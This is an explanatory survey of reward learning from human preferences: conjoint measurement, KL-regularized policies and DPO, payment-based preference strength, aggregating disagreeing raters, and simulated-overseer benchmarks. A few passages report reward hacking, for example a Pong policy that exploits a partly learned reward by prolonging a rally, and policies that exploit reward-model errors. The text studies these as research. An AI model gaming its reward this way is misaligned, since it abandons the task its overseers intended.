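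Bouyssou and Pirlot call this a standard sequence and compare it to measuring a rod by laying copies of a shorter rod end to end. The developer can use the step from 50 to 60 percent accuracy to measure length. Suppose the overseer considers a 210-word answer with 50 percent accuracy equal to a 250-word answer with 60 percent. Then 300, 250 and 210 words have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The developer can find the utilities of lengths between these by starting with a smaller unit.

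The method works only if the overseer's preferences meet certain conditions. The overseer must be able to rank all the answers consistently, and preferences about length must not depend on accuracy, or the reverse. The features need enough levels to supply the matches, and enough small steps must eventually add up to any larger one. With only two features, the preferences must also satisfy double cancellation, which the example illustrates:

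- The overseer considers 75 percent and 300 words equal to 50 percent and 210 words.
- The overseer considers 50 percent and 250 words equal to 60 percent and 300 words.
- The overseer must therefore consider 75 percent and 250 words equal to 60 percent and 210 words.

Under an additive reward, each statement is an equation between sums of utilities. If we add the first two equations and cancel the utilities of 50 percent and 300 words, which appear on both sides, we get the third. An overseer who accepts the first two statements but disagrees with the third does not have an additive reward over these features.

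*A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026) uses a proof-checking program to show that this condition doesn't follow from the other ordinal conditions. A developer with two features therefore has to assume it or test it. With three or more features that matter, it isn't needed as a separate condition, but preferences about every group of features must be independent of the other features, which is a stronger requirement.

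When the conditions hold, the order determines the utilities except for a common unit and a separate origin for each feature. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the order, and neither does adding 5 to every accuracy utility and 2 to every length utility. But doubling only the accuracy utilities would change some of the choices.

When features have few levels, comparisons can leave much more of the reward undetermined. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example in which one feature has three levels and the other has two. For the Mars prompt, the overseer might grade answers as right, partly right or wrong, and as short or long. If a right answer is worth 3 more than a wrong one, and a short answer 2.5 more than a long one, then a partly right answer could be worth either 1 or 2 more than a wrong one, because both values put all six combinations in the same order.

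Ties can determine utilities even when every feature is yes or no. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* relates uniqueness to having enough ties that give independent equations. Suppose correctness is worth 3, and concision, politeness and neat formatting are worth 1 each. The overseer finds wrong answers with exactly one of these extras equally good, whichever extra it is, so the extras must have equal weights. The overseer also finds a right answer with no extras as good as a wrong answer with all three, so correctness must be worth three times as much as each extra. If the weights don't add up to equal totals like this, such ties may never occur. Bouyssou and Pirlot suggest turning each preference into an inequality and using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to explore all the utilities that fit.

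They also note that analysts seldom use standard sequences in practice. People find it hard to say when two imaginary options are exactly equal, and a mistake in an early match carries over into later ones. Asking which feature is more important doesn't replace the procedure, because the answer depends on the levels being compared. Accuracy may matter more than length when accuracy rises from 50 to 95 percent, but less when it rises from 94 to 95.

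Conjoint measurement also assumes, without proving, that the true reward is a sum. If a sum of utilities fits an order, the product of their exponentials fits it equally well. As *The Rasch Model* explains, the theory tests whether some rescaling that keeps the order could remove an interaction between features. Suppose concision is worth 1 in a right answer and only 0.1 in a wrong one, so that the true Mars rewards are 4, 3, 0.1 and 0. An additive reward of 4, 3, 1 and 0 gives the same order but overstates the value of a short wrong answer.

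### Which uncertainties change the policy

The effect of these uncertainties on fine-tuning depends on what the best policy is under the KL penalty. For a single prompt, the policy should maximise this quantity:

Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Each sum runs over all possible outputs, and the probabilities π(y|x) have to add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard tool for problems with a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives:

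r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] − β + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every output, the reward minus the penalty must also be the same for every output. Otherwise the policy could improve by moving some probability to an output with a higher net reward. Solving for π gives the best policy:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ ρ(y|x) · exp[r(x, y)/β]

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the Mars example, where this rule gave 70, 26, 3 and 1 percent at β = 1, every answer has a net reward of 2.98. The penalty term subtracts 1.02 from A's reward of 4 because A became more likely, and adds 2.98 to D's reward of 0 because D became less likely. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a form of Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) in the role of the evidence.

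Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(c/β), so the policy stays the same. It therefore doesn't matter here that Bradley–Terry comparisons leave this constant undetermined. The freedom to choose the constant also lets DPO work without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every group of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β · log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]. For the Mars answers, this reward is 1.02, 0.02, −1.98 and −2.98, which has the same gaps as 4, 3, 1 and 0.

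The unit of reward acts like the penalty. Doubling all the rewards and doubling β leaves r/β unchanged, so a developer who doesn't know the unit can compensate by adjusting β. The other uncertainties can lead to different policies:

| What the data leave open | Another reward that fits (A, B, C, D) | Policy at β = 1, in percent | Can changing β correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 104, 103, 101, 100 | 70, 26, 3, 1 | No need |
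| The unit | 8, 6, 2, 0 | 88, 12, 0, 0 | Yes, with β = 2 |
| All gaps, with a known order | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 64, 24, 9, 3 | No |
| The split between two features, if people compare only A with D | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 49, 1, 49, 1 | No |
| The link between two pairs | 4, 3, 101, 100 | 0, 0, 73, 27 | No |

With the evenly spaced rewards, lowering β to 0.85 brings answer A back to 70 percent, but the policy still gives a wrong answer about 9 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent under the true reward. The error remains because the true gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, and changing β only rescales the rewards, which keeps equal gaps equal. Conjoint measurement determines more than a plain order does, leaving only the origins and a common unit unknown. The origins cancel, and adjusting β can compensate for the unit.

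Adjusting β works only if the unit is the same for all prompts. If people are half as consistent on a harder prompt, the gaps between its fitted rewards shrink by half. For an answer set like the Mars one, the rewards become 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the policy gives a wrong answer 18 percent of the time at β = 1. Constants and units also matter when a developer has to choose between whole models that do well on different prompts. An impossibility theorem by Whitfill and Slocum applies to that choice.

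The formula describes the optimal policy, which training may not reach. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that many practical algorithms optimise only an approximation of this objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of reference resets, where the developer periodically replaces the starting model in the KL penalty with the current policy. In theory, training to the optimum k times with resets gives the same policy as training once with β/k. In experiments, both approaches reached similar reward model scores, but resets led to a significantly higher true reward.

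In tasks with many steps, potential shaping does not change the best policy. Skalse and colleagues prove this both for ordinary reinforcement learning and for a version that rewards randomness in the policy, which resembles a KL penalty with a uniform starting model. They conclude that the uncertainty that most kinds of data leave about the reward is harmless when the policy acts in the same environment.

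Error-free comparisons determine only the order of the outcomes, which may not be enough to identify the best action when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a system must choose between an action that always leads to outcome B and one that leads to A or D with equal probability. If the true rewards for A, B, C and D are 4, 3, 1 and 0, B is worth 3 and the gamble is worth 2 on average. If the rewards are instead 100, 3, 2.9 and 0, the order is the same, but the gamble is worth 50 and becomes the better choice. A language model faces such gambles when the value of its reply depends on what the user does next.

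Uncertainty about the reward that is harmless in one environment can become a serious problem when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a bridge that is dry half the time, and the reward is 4 for a dry crossing and 0 for a wet one. From expert demonstrations, we can learn at most that crossing is worth 2 on average, which would also be true if the rewards were 100 and −96. If the bridge later becomes dry 90 percent of the time, crossing is worth 3.6 under the true rewards and 80.4 under the others. Skalse and colleagues prove that in such cases the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment behaves differently. Comparisons of whole runs avoid this problem because the overseer sees which crossings were wet, but they still can't determine the rewards for steps that were unreachable when people compared the runs.

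Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data together determine more about the reward than either does alone whenever each settles something the other leaves open. In the example with two unlinked pairs, comparisons show that A is 1 better than B and C is 1 better than D. If B and C are also scored on a known scale, at 3 and 1, then A must be 4 and D must be 0.

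## Preference strength and trade-offs between prompts

Fine-tuning changes a model's answers to thousands of prompts at once, and it can improve some answers while making others worse. To choose between two such changes, a developer needs to know how much better or worse the answers become. Error-free comparisons show only which answer to each prompt is better.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only this kind of data can always find the best model available. In their example, model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has better spelling and style on two others. The first overseer below has the values from their example, and the second cares much less about the medical error:

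| Prompt | Better answer | Value to first overseer | Value to second overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.2 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All three | | A is better by 99.6 | B is better by 0.2 |

Both overseers choose A's answer once and B's answer twice. Their data are identical, so any method returns the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the two overseers agree about every pair of answers to the same prompt.

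The theorem assumes comparisons without errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate would reveal the missing values, since 55 percent of people would choose the better answer when the gap in reward is 0.2 and practically everyone would when it is 100. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people can agree just as completely about a spelling mistake as about dangerous medical advice, so agreement is a poor measure of importance. Even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, a million unanimous choices would show only that the gap is probably above 13, which isn't enough to distinguish a gap of 20 from one of 100.

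How often raters choose an answer also depends on how carefully they read. Suppose raters read every short answer but only half of the long medical ones, and guess when they haven't read. If every careful reader prefers the safe medical answer, 75 percent of raters choose it, which implies a reward gap of 1.1. A spelling correction that 95 percent of raters choose looks more important, with a gap of 2.9. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), comparison frequencies alone cannot separate reward from attention and default choices, and a fitted Bradley–Terry model can reverse the true order.

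### When improvements compete

If a policy could give the best answer to every prompt, the developer would only need to know how the answers to each prompt rank, because they would never have to give up one improvement for another. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem matters because real policies have limits. A network can represent only some policies, and the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to the starting model.

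Suppose each of the three prompts is equally common and has two possible answers, which the starting model gives equally often. The developer allows a total KL divergence of 0.69 across the prompts, just enough to make one answer certain. For the first overseer, the result depends on where this budget goes:

| Use of the KL budget | Better medical answer | Better answer to each other prompt | Gain in expected value |
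|---|---|---|---|
| All on the medical prompt | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Equal shares | 83% | 83% | 33 |
| All on the other two | 50% | 89% | 0.2 |

The comparisons don't show which of these plans is better. A method that infers the same gap for every prompt would assign equal shares and lose about a third of the possible gain. A KL penalty with a fixed β creates the same problem, because it weights divergence equally on every prompt, so the policy moves furthest where the fitted gap is widest.

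An improvement's value also depends on how often the prompt comes up. If users asked the other two questions a thousand times for every medical question, B's small improvements would add up to 200 and outweigh A's.

Whitfill and Slocum also work out what data would be enough. They assume that the overseer's preferences among models satisfy four standard axioms of decision theory: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The value of a model is then the sum of its expected rewards on all prompts. These rewards are fixed except for a harmless constant for each prompt and a unit of measurement shared by all prompts. A developer therefore needs to know how large the reward gaps between responses are on one prompt relative to another. The sum cannot represent an overseer who considers a second medical error worse than the first.

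One experiment tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run to test whether training improves some prompts at the expense of others. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. This doesn't prove that the model's limits made these increases unavoidable.

### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy comes from experimental economics. A rater sees two answers, picks the better one and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. At any higher price, the rater would rather keep the money and accept the worse answer. The reward model then minimises this loss, where w is the payment:

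loss = (r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) − w)²

If a rater would pay 3 to get answer A about Mars instead of answer C, the loss is zero when A's reward is 3 higher than C's. Unlike the margin losses for graded comparisons, this loss also penalizes gaps that are too wide. Whitfill and Slocum prove that training on this reward finds the best feasible model if there is enough data to cover every pair and the payments equal the true gaps. Their experiments use a version that trains the policy directly, as DPO does.

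Five raters, some of them undergraduates and some freelancers with labelling experience, judged more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Stating a payment took 6 to 10 percent longer than making a plain comparison, according to an informal account. For some judgements, Whitfill and Slocum tried replacing payments with values relative to a reference improvement, which was set at 1. Each training pair had only one rater. On a small separate set that several people judged, the raters agreed about 67 percent of the time.

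Whitfill and Slocum drew one example at random from the high payments and one from the low ones. In the first, a rater valued a proper answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In the second, a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth 0.13. These amounts are sensible, but anyone can see that an error message is useless, whereas a rater will pay a lot to avoid a dangerous medical answer only if they recognise the danger.

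### Do the payments measure preference strength?

To check whether payments add information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on them and another on the choices alone, using DPO. They then compared each model's predicted reward gaps with the actual payments for held-out pairs. The model trained on payments had a 56 percent lower squared error.

Part of that difference may come from the units. The DPO model was not trained on payment amounts. If the true payments are 1, 2 and 3 and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, every ratio is right but the mean squared error is 4.7. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to match the spread of Bradley–Terry rewards, which removes the crudest mismatch. But DPO can learn gaps that are much too wide from single labels, and they report no correction for this. A fairer test would first multiply the DPO predictions by a constant fitted on separate data.

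They also treat the distribution of the payments as evidence against Bradley–Terry, because it is more sharply peaked and has thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This argument fails because the model assumes a logistic curve only for the errors people make on the same pair, while the gaps of different pairs can have any distribution. If every pair had a gap of 1, all the payments would be equal, and the model could still correctly predict that 73 percent of people choose the better answer. Testing the model would require having many people judge each pair and checking whether the share who choose the better answer rises with the average payment as the logistic curve predicts.

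The strongest evidence for payments comes from an experiment with two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for raters to say which model they preferred overall. The raters also compared the answers to each prompt and stated payments. A program then used either the comparisons or the payments to choose a mixture of the two models. It gave more weight to the rater's preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases with payments and in 83 percent with comparisons. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment-based mixture was right 92 percent of the time and the comparison-based mixture 33 percent, counting ties as right for both.

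The same people supplied the payments and the overall verdicts, so this experiment shows that raters' payments reflect their own priorities, but not that those priorities match anyone else's. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the advantage.

In a simulation, an existing reward model replaced the overseer and labelled pairs of answers with either the exact gap in reward or only which answer was better. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the gaps reached a 50 percent higher average reward than one trained only on which answer was better, and it did better after 2,000 steps than the other model did after more than 14,000. The labels contained no noise, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what preference strength can add than to an estimate of what human payments would achieve.

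With the real payments, the benefits were smaller:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance according to an AI judge | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
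| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The theory predicts this pattern of gains on important pairs and losses on matters of style. But random guessing would score 50 percent on the first measure, so neither model learned much about which answers people prefer. The results also varied greatly with β. At β = 0.01, the model trained on payments scored 65 percent and the other scored 50, while at β = 0.25 both scored 34 percent, well below chance.

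The two methods also use different losses, so the payments may not explain all of the improvement. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes a more controlled test with image generators. When the developers replaced the scores in their method with evenly spaced ranks, the method still beat an existing ranking method, so the loss helped even without preference strength. Training on the full scores also beat training on only the best image, on all five measures. That gain may come from preference strength, the order of the other images, or both.

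Payments also depend on wealth. Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a given rater, which is plausible for small sums. But a rich rater might offer $10 for an improvement when a poor rater who cares just as much offers $1. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each rater's payments by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of wealth but also any real difference in how much the raters care. The payments were also hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments.

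Researchers can check stated payments against other judgements from the same people. For *PRISM-X* (2026), participants rated four chatbots from 0 to 100 and then said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10. Researchers can use such data to test whether people's prices and ratings agree about whole models, without adding up values over prompts.

Removing differences between raters suits Whitfill and Slocum's purpose, because they want to follow the preferences of one developer and treat the raters as stand-ins for that developer. It is harder to justify when a model has to serve people who disagree.

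### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose 90 percent of people slightly prefer reply 2 to reply 1, and the other 10 percent find reply 2 offensive. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give these rewards:

| Group | Share of people | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Minority | 10% | 0.5 | −10 |
| Average | | 0.5 | −0.1 |

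Reply 1's reward is 0.6 higher on average. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, 62 percent of the majority and almost nobody in the minority choose reply 2, which amounts to 56 percent of everyone. A reward model trained on the pooled choices therefore scores reply 2 higher by 0.24. With equal starting probabilities and β = 1, the policy gives reply 2 with probability 0.56, compared with 0.35 if it used the average rewards. The outcome would be the same if the minority's reward for reply 2 were −100, because almost all of them already choose reply 1.

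Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks each output by its Borda count, its average chance of beating the alternatives. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and hurts low-income students badly.

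A compromise that few people like much can also win pairwise comparisons. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swaps the values for long and short, and the last third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one only 1, but the medium summary wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons with either. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe this as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. A developer may want that, but it doesn't give the highest average reward.

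The ranking can also depend on which other replies people compared. Suppose half the people value reply 1 at 6 and reply 2 at 1, and the other half value reply 1 at 3 and reply 2 at 9. Reply 2 has the higher average and narrowly wins the comparison. Now add a third reply that everyone values at 2. Reply 1 beats it 86 percent of the time and reply 2 only 63 percent, so reply 1 now ranks first, although nobody's opinion of the first two replies has changed.

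No other way of processing anonymous comparisons can reliably recover the average rewards. Shirali and colleagues prove this by multiplying everyone's rewards in a population by 100, then adding people who are indifferent to everything until they make up 99 percent of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but nearly all the choices become coin tosses. The same would happen to a population with the opposite averages, so the data can't distinguish the two populations.

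Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend RLHF in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* by showing that, when each pair has a single label, the reward model gives the highest reward to any output that a majority prefers to every other output. This doesn't help the offended minority, because the majority prefers reply 2. Their proposal to combine several labels per pair by majority vote makes matters worse for this minority, because reply 2 then wins every recorded comparison.

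### How much average reward pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst possible loss from pooling. They divide the highest average reward any policy could achieve by the average reward a training method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population. A distortion of 2 means users could get as little as half the highest possible average reward.

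Their calculation gives each person rewards between 0 and 1 and assumes Bradley–Terry choices with consistency k. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this limit, however many people take part:

(k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

The limit is 1.08 when k is 1, 2.5 when k is 5 and 5.0 when k is 10. The worst case is worse when people are more consistent, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

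To see where the loss comes from, let k be 5. Suppose 20 percent of people value reply X at 1 and all other replies at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and all other replies at 0.1. X then wins half of its comparisons, because the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one. The other replies also split their comparisons evenly. X's average reward is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the others' 0.08, but the data doesn't distinguish X from them. If there are many replies, a method will almost certainly choose one of the others.

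Training towards a Nash equilibrium, which Huang and colleagues use for cyclic preferences, achieves the best possible guarantee. RLHF's guarantee is weaker. Gölz and colleagues show that without a KL limit, its distortion is at most the square of the limit above, or 6.4 when k is 5. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. In their example, people mostly compare two replies with a third that the policy can almost never give. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of ranking the first two replies correctly, even though the policy can only choose between those two.

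In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the outputs people compare and those of the starting model. When the two match, RLHF with clipped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. The mismatch was probably mild for InstructGPT, since most of its comparisons used outputs generated before reinforcement learning.

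A developer who knows something about the users can also give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results with held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, the best single choice of coffees was 1.08 times as good as what the group-specific policy offered. The ratio was 1.28 under Nash training that treated everyone alike. Both losses are modest, so real disagreements may be far milder than the worst cases in the theory.

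Asking each person for more than one comparison also helps. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can show which preferences occur together, and under certain conditions this is enough to identify the types of people in the population. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

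### A common unit between people

Scores can avoid the problem in principle. Fitting by squared error recovers each output's average score, so reply 1 would win if people could report their rewards as 0.5, 1 and −10. But on a five-point scale, the majority might give reply 1 a 3 and reply 2 a 4, while the minority gives them a 3 and a 1. Reply 2 then averages 3.7 and reply 1 only 3, because the lowest score on the scale understates how strongly the minority objects to reply 2.

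Standardising each person's scores has the same effect. With two replies, everyone's scores become 1 and −1, whether the original gap was 0.5 or 10.5, so the majority wins. An unlimited scale without standardising would protect the minority, but someone who wrote −1,000 instead of −10 would have about a hundred times as much influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

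Averaging people's rewards requires a common unit but not a common zero, because adding 10 to all of one person's scores raises every reply's average by the same amount. Other ways of combining rewards require a common zero too. Suppose one person gives replies A and B rewards of 1 and 2, another gives them 5 and 2, and the developer wants the reply whose lowest reward is highest. That is reply B. Adding 10 to both of the first person's rewards changes none of that person's comparisons, but reply A now wins. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards avoids this dependence on arbitrary constants.

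Someone still has to choose how much weight each person gets, and choosing a unit does this implicitly. A scale from 0 to 1, like the one Gölz and colleagues use, gives everyone the same maximum stake, and dividing by standard deviations gives everyone's scores the same spread. Measuring preferences by how many dollars people would pay gives more weight to people with more money. In the college example, the students who most need to hear about the grant would be least able to pay for that information.

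## Tests in simplified environments with a known reward

In a video game or a robot simulation, researchers can write the true reward themselves and hide it from the system they are training. A typical test has six steps.

1. The researchers choose a task and a true reward, such as how fast a simulated robot moves to the right.
2. A policy attempts the task, and a program cuts its behaviour into short clips.
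3. A simulated overseer, which is also a program, adds up the true reward in each clip and turns the totals into answers. It can report a total as a score or pick the clip with the higher total.
4. The researchers fit a reward model to the answers, with squared error for scores and the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons.
5. A policy trains on the reward model's numbers and never sees the true reward.
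6. The researchers measure that policy by the true reward, usually alongside a policy that trained on the true reward directly.

The true reward can be a weighted sum of features. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, wrote this one for a simulated jet that has to follow another:

reward = −(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × tilt error)

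The tilt error measures how far apart the two jets' upward directions are. The reward model receives 30 features, including these three, and must learn from comparisons which ones matter. Bewley and colleagues spent several hours adjusting the formulas for their three flying tasks until the behaviour looked reasonable, and that effort is a good reason to learn rewards instead of writing them by hand.

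Knowing the true reward lets researchers separate problems that are hard to tell apart when people give the answers. They can see how closely the reward model recovers the true reward, how many answers it needs, and what happens when a tenth of the answers are wrong. They can also detect a policy exploiting the reward model's mistakes, because the predicted reward rises while the true reward doesn't.

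These tests also leave out much of what makes learning from people difficult. The program that stands in for a person processes everything in a clip, applies one fixed reward, doesn't get tired and costs almost nothing to run. When researchers add errors, they often draw them from the Bradley–Terry model and then fit that same model, as Bewley and colleagues did, so the model's assumption about errors is true by construction.

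### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues ran tests on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, setting the pattern for later tests. They first had to remove clues about the goal. In the standard robot tasks, an episode can end when the robot falls over, so a policy could learn that falling matters without the overseer's help. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty that the system had to learn about. In the games, they blacked out the score and hid the signals that mark the loss of a life.

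With 700 comparisons from the simulated overseer, the trained policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward in all the robot tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it was also high for behaviour that usually comes before a reward.

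The Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, policies trained with 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or came close to policies trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, they got near that level, but more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never reached it.

The timing of the comparisons affected what the policy learned. When the simulated overseer judged only clips from the start of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the same rally going endlessly. The overseer's answers were all correct, but the reward model had learned only the part of the true reward that showed up in early play, and the policy then optimized that part to an extreme.

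Christiano and colleagues also varied the length of the clips. Human contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two 1-to-2-second clips. Shortening the clips further saved little time, because people first had to work out what was going on. For longer clips, comparison time rose roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which comparison time was still roughly proportional to length. In the robot tasks, performance was far worse when the simulated overseer compared single frames than when it compared the same number of clip pairs.

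### Exact scores against comparisons

To see what is lost by using comparisons, Christiano and colleagues instead trained the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward, using squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. On the Atari games, the two methods often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better.

Exact totals for 700 clips determine which clip is better in each of about 245,000 pairs, so the worse results from scores can't be due to a lack of information and must come from the fitting. The likely cause, as mentioned earlier, is that the size of the rewards varied so much. Clipping the rewards avoided this problem in the Atari games but would not have suited the robots, because the relative size of the rewards matters for learning their tasks.

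The experiment therefore compares two ways of fitting a reward model more than it compares two kinds of judgement. Using another loss or turning the totals into pairs might have closed the gap on the robot tasks. The simulated overseer also made no errors, so the test leaves out the inconsistency of human scores, which was the main reason for using comparisons.

### Overseers that make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated overseers with human-like faults. Suppose each clip has three steps. Clip 1 earns a reward of 10 in its first step and nothing afterwards, and clip 2 earns 9 in its last step and nothing before. The overseers then answer as follows, with thresholds chosen for this example:

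| Simulated overseer | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the higher total | Clip 1 |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry model | Clip 1, 73% of the time |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | Clip 1, 90% of the time |
| Tie-calling | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than 2 | Tie |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both totals are below 12 | None |
| Short-sighted | Multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it | Clip 2, by 9 to 8.1 |

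The short-sighted rule imitates a viewer who mostly remembers how a clip ended. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry 65 percent of the weight.

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken overseers. Label smoothing, which trains the reward model on probabilities slightly above 0 or below 1, did not solve this problem. *B-Pref* has no simulated overseer that gives scores, so its results don't show whether learning from scores would have been affected as much. Later work on noisy comparisons, such as *RIME* (2024), reuses most of these overseers.

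On the hardest walking task, which used a four-legged robot, the overseers that called ties or skipped comparisons led to better policies than the perfect overseer. Ties probably helped because they keep the rewards of similar clips close together, whereas a perfect overseer picks a winner even when two totals are almost equal.

The choice of questions also mattered on this task. Asking about pairs where the reward model was uncertain worked better than picking pairs at random, even though more of the uncertain pairs were ties. Christiano and colleagues had also chosen pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but this made performance worse in some of their tasks.

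### Small tasks that isolate one failure

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) designed tiny tasks that each test for one cause of failure, whereas a walking robot can fail for many reasons at once. They tested Christiano and colleagues' method, using error-free comparisons, and methods that learn from an expert's demonstrations. They repeated each test 15 times with different random seeds.

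In one task, the policy has to choose correctly between two options ten times in a row, and any wrong choice leads to a dead end with no reward. A policy that chooses at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. The comparison method did worse on this task than the methods that learn from demonstrations, because an overseer can't prefer a success that never appears in a clip. In another task, the expert starts in a different place from the policy, so the demonstrations never show the part of the environment where the policy has to act. Only the comparison method succeeded, because its overseer judges the policy's own behavior.

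The comparison method's results also varied widely between seeds, with some runs reaching expert level and others doing little better than chance. Freire and colleagues suspect that the training loop is the cause. Halfway through training, a policy may reach an excellent situation it has never seen. The reward model's prediction there is essentially random, so it is probably lower than the prediction for a familiar, merely good situation. The policy then learns to avoid the excellent situation, the overseer sees no more clips of it, and the prediction is never corrected. This problem doesn't depend on comparisons, so a method that learned from scores in the same loop should have it too.

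Freire and colleagues tried three remedies. The most reliable was to have the policy act at random 10 percent of the time when producing clips for the overseer, which matched or clearly improved on the original method in every task. A bonus for unusual behaviour helped in the ten-choice task but made the policy wander too much in two others. Slowing the policy's training helped modestly in the ten-choice task.

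One failure does come from the use of comparisons. In a pair of tasks, every step earns 1 in one version and −1 in the other, and the policy can either keep going or end the episode early. It should keep going in the first version and stop in the second. The program tested by Freire and colleagues compares clips of equal length, so every pair is a tie in both versions. The reward model therefore learns nothing and keeps its initial reward, which is sometimes right by chance. Comparisons between equal-length clips cannot reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. Scores would reveal it, because a five-step clip would total 5 in the first version and −5 in the second.

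### Six kinds of feedback side by side

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran the broadest of these comparisons. They used ten environments: six walking, running or swimming robots, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. For each environment, they collected clips of up to 50 steps from policies at different stages of training and produced six kinds of feedback:

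| Kind of feedback | What the program supplies | How the reward model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A number from 1 to 10 for a clip | As a score |
| Comparison | The better of two clips | As a comparison |
| Demonstration | A clip of an expert policy | As preferred to random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's better attempt from the same starting point | As preferred to the original clip |
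| Description | The average true reward of a group of similar steps | As a score |
| Comparison of descriptions | The group with the higher average | As a comparison |

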